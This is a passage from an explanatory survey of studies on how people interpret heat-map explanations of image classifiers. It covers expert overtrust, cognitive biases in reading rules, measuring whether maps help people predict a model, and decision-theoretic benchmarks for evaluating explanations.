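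- odds of quill after seeing the map = odds before × e^(λ × (similarity to own quill map − similarity to own toaster map))

Here e is about 2.72, and λ sets how strongly the comparison affects people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks there is an 80% chance that the AI has labelled a picture "toaster" and a 20% chance that it has labelled it "quill", so the odds of "quill" are 0.25. The heat map has a similarity of 0.9 to the map they would draw for a quill and 0.2 to the one they would draw for a toaster. If λ is 3, the odds of "quill" rise by a factor of about 8 to roughly 2, or a 67% chance.

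The researchers tested the theory on 89 pictures. An image classifier had labelled 30 of them correctly and 59 incorrectly. Participants had to say which of two labels the classifier had given, and one of the two was always the true label. The 41 people who saw no heat maps chose the true label 73% of the time, although the classifier had chosen it for only a third of the pictures. This fits the idea that people expect an AI to label pictures as they would themselves.

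Another 46 people saw heat maps. Their predictions were 14 percentage points more accurate on the classifier's mistakes and slightly less accurate on its correct answers. For 33 of the 89 pictures, the heat map made people's predictions worse.

Separate groups of participants drew the regions they considered important for each label, and the researchers used these drawings to predict how people would respond to the heat maps. Predicted and actual accuracy for each picture correlated at 0.86. Some of that success comes from the starting beliefs, which the researchers took from people who saw no maps, but the full theory was significantly more accurate than a version that used only those beliefs.

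If the scan classifier's heat map covers only the watermark, it looks nothing like the region a doctor would mark for pneumonia or any other lung disease. Under the theory, both similarities are then zero, so the odds don't change, and the doctor still expects the classifier to make the same diagnosis a doctor would. A real doctor would probably find such a map suspicious, but the formula doesn't account for that reaction, and the experiment did not test it.

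### Are experts better judges?

Knowing which evidence is relevant might help experts spot a wrong explanation, but it can also make them too ready to accept an explanation that cites the right evidence. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students to rate invented models from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

Some of these models read chest X-rays. Each came with a heat map that highlighted either the relevant part of the lung or an irrelevant area, and with a score, either very high or very low, for how faithful the map was. When the score was high, doctors rated the model 1.81 points higher if the map highlighted the relevant area. This is sensible because a faithful map of the wrong area reveals a bad model. When the score was low, the difference was still 1.11 points, even though an unfaithful map reveals very little about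 the model.

This effect seems to come from knowledge of the subject rather than from something peculiar to doctors. The researchers taught the students, but not the doctors, to tell male monarch butterflies from females. On models for that task, the students' ratings, rather than the doctors', depended on whether the map highlighted the right part of the picture, regardless of the map's faithfulness score.

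The paper also concludes that laypeople base their trust on the faithfulness score. The evidence here is much weaker, since only one of the four relevant comparisons was statistically significant. On the X-rays, the students' ratings hardly depended on the score or the highlighted area. The study had few participants and used scores far more clear-cut than real ones, so it is best taken as a sign that expertise doesn't protect people from this mistake.

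A developer could apparently gain some approval from doctors by highlighting the right part of the lung, regardless of what the model had used. Herman warned about this kind of persuasive explanation. If users misunderstand how the model works, at some point an explanation scores better by agreeing with them than by matching the model. Herman thinks fields such as machine translation can tolerate this bias more easily, because their goal is to match what people do.

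Herman suggests producing explanations in two steps. Developers would first make an explanation as accurate as its format allows, for example a decision tree 40 levels deep. They would then adapt it to the reader, perhaps by cutting the tree to 10 levels. They could test the full tree's accuracy without involving people, and measure how much accuracy the shorter tree had lost.

Readers can also misunderstand an accurate explanation. Kliegr and colleagues review how cognitive biases might affect people's interpretation of rules such as "if a film was released in 2006 and is in English, then its rating is good". People tend to overlook sample size, so a rule that was right about 9 films out of 10 may impress them more than one right about 80 out of 100. Confirmation bias may lead an analyst to pick out the rules that support an existing theory. A rule may become more appealing just because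 the analyst has seen it several times, and the information that comes first may have the most influence.

People can even misread the word "and". In one study of the Linda problem, about a quarter of participants took "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" to cover everyone in either group. Someone who read the film rule that way would think it applied to every film from 2006 and every film in English. The review suggests remedies for each bias, such as giving counts instead of percentages. Its predictions come from general psychology, though, and it calls for experiments on people reading rules produced by machine learning.

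### Can people predict the model?

Researchers can involve people in a test without asking for their opinion of an explanation. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured whether heat maps teach people to predict a classifier's answers. Participants studied five pictures along with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, heat maps. They then predicted its answers to seven new pictures, and repeated the whole process twice more with other pictures. The score was:

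- utility = accuracy of people who trained with heat maps ÷ accuracy of people who trained without them, where 1 means that the maps made no difference

The researchers combined the results of the three rounds into one figure. People saw no heat maps during the test, so a map could not give away the answer. It could help only by teaching them something about the classifier that also applied to new pictures. The prediction test for self-explanations described earlier differs in that it lets the predictor read the explanation of a similar case.

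The 1,150 participants were divided among three tasks. In the first, a classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a classifier told apart two families of plants by their leaves, which few people can do. In the third, a classifier often confused two species of fox. In the animal tasks, the classifier was wrong about half of the pictures, so people who just named the animal would do badly. The table shows three of the six heat-map methods and maps unrelated to the classifier.

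| Heat maps | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM was the most useful method for huskies and wolves but did not reliably help with the leaves. Saliency reliably helped only with the leaves, and no method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect the methods failed on the foxes because a heat map shows which part of an image affected the classifier's decision but not what about that part mattered. People can guess the rule if the map highlights snow behind a wolf, but if it highlights the ears of two foxes that look much alike, they still don't know which feature of the ears the classifier used.

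The researchers also gave each method a standard faithfulness score, which is computed much like comprehensiveness but by deleting pixels instead of words. The methods that scored best were no more useful to people than the others, and may have been slightly less useful.

Jacovi and Goldberg object to using people's performance as evidence that explanations are faithful. They imagine heat maps that highlight random words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when its explanations looked sensible, and their decisions would improve even though every explanation was false.

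This trick would not work in the experiment by Colin and colleagues, because participants made their predictions without seeing heat maps. But a false explanation could still do well. Suppose most of the pictures with snow also contain pine trees, and the heat maps highlight the trees when the classifier is using the snow. People would learn to expect "wolf" whenever they saw pines, and they would usually be right. To expose the mistake, the test would have to include pictures of snow without pines and pines without snow. Accurate explanations can also fail the test if they are too complicated to learn from. A good result is therefore stronger evidence that an explanation is useful than that it is faithful.

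### An ideal decision-maker as the benchmark

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites an analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with help from AI, which found that explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. Such results are hard to interpret, because the explanations may have been bad, people may have used them badly, or the task may have left no room for improvement.

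Guo and colleagues propose measuring people against an ideal decision-maker. This is an imaginary agent that knows exactly how the available information relates to the facts, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and always picks the action with the best expected score. No human could do better on average with the same information. The difference between two of its scores shows how much a task has to offer:

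- value of information = its average score when it sees each case − its average score when it knows only how common each outcome is

One example from Guo and colleagues is a doctor deciding whether to perform a biopsy. The biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, and skipping it scores, say, 0.5. Suppose 40% of patients have the disease. An agent that knows only this should skip every biopsy, for an average score of 0.5. Now suppose scans divide the patients into two equal groups, with a 70% and a 10% chance of disease. The agent performs a biopsy only in the high-risk group and averages (0.7 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.6. The scans therefore raise the average score by 0.1. If they raised it by almost nothing, testing explanations on this task would be pointless. With the same scoring and real hospital data, Guo and colleagues put the value at about 0.12.

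They also prove that the ideal decision-maker gains nothing from an explanation if it already has the model's input and answer, because an explanation computed from these can't add any information. In the invented example, no explanation of a model that reads these scans could take anyone above 0.6. Explanations can still help people because people don't extract all the information in the scan by themselves. Researchers can therefore measure how much of the available value people capture without an explanation, and how much of the rest they gain with one.

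The proof covers explanations of a single, fixed model. The network's internal activity might show which of two models wrote a text, even when the text doesn't.

Hullman argues in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that this approach would also expose a common flaw in studies with human participants. Researchers often score a task differently from how they described it, or never tell participants the scoring rule. If they ask for as many correct answers as possible but then penalize missed diseases more than unnecessary biopsies, a participant who followed the instructions perfectly will look like a poor decision-maker.

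The ideal decision-maker shows how well people could have done, but doesn't by itself show whether an explanation is true. In the biopsy task, a false explanation can improve a doctor's decision by drawing attention to the right part of the lung. Researchers who care about faithfulness can choose a task in which people judge a fact about the model. In Hullman's example, an auditor reads a model's output and an explanation of its internal activity, then decides whether its developers trained it on toxic comments. An auditor could likewise decide whether the scan classifier relies on the watermark. To score the auditor's answers, researchers would first have to find out whether it does, which they could do by removing the watermark from the scans and rerunning the classifier.
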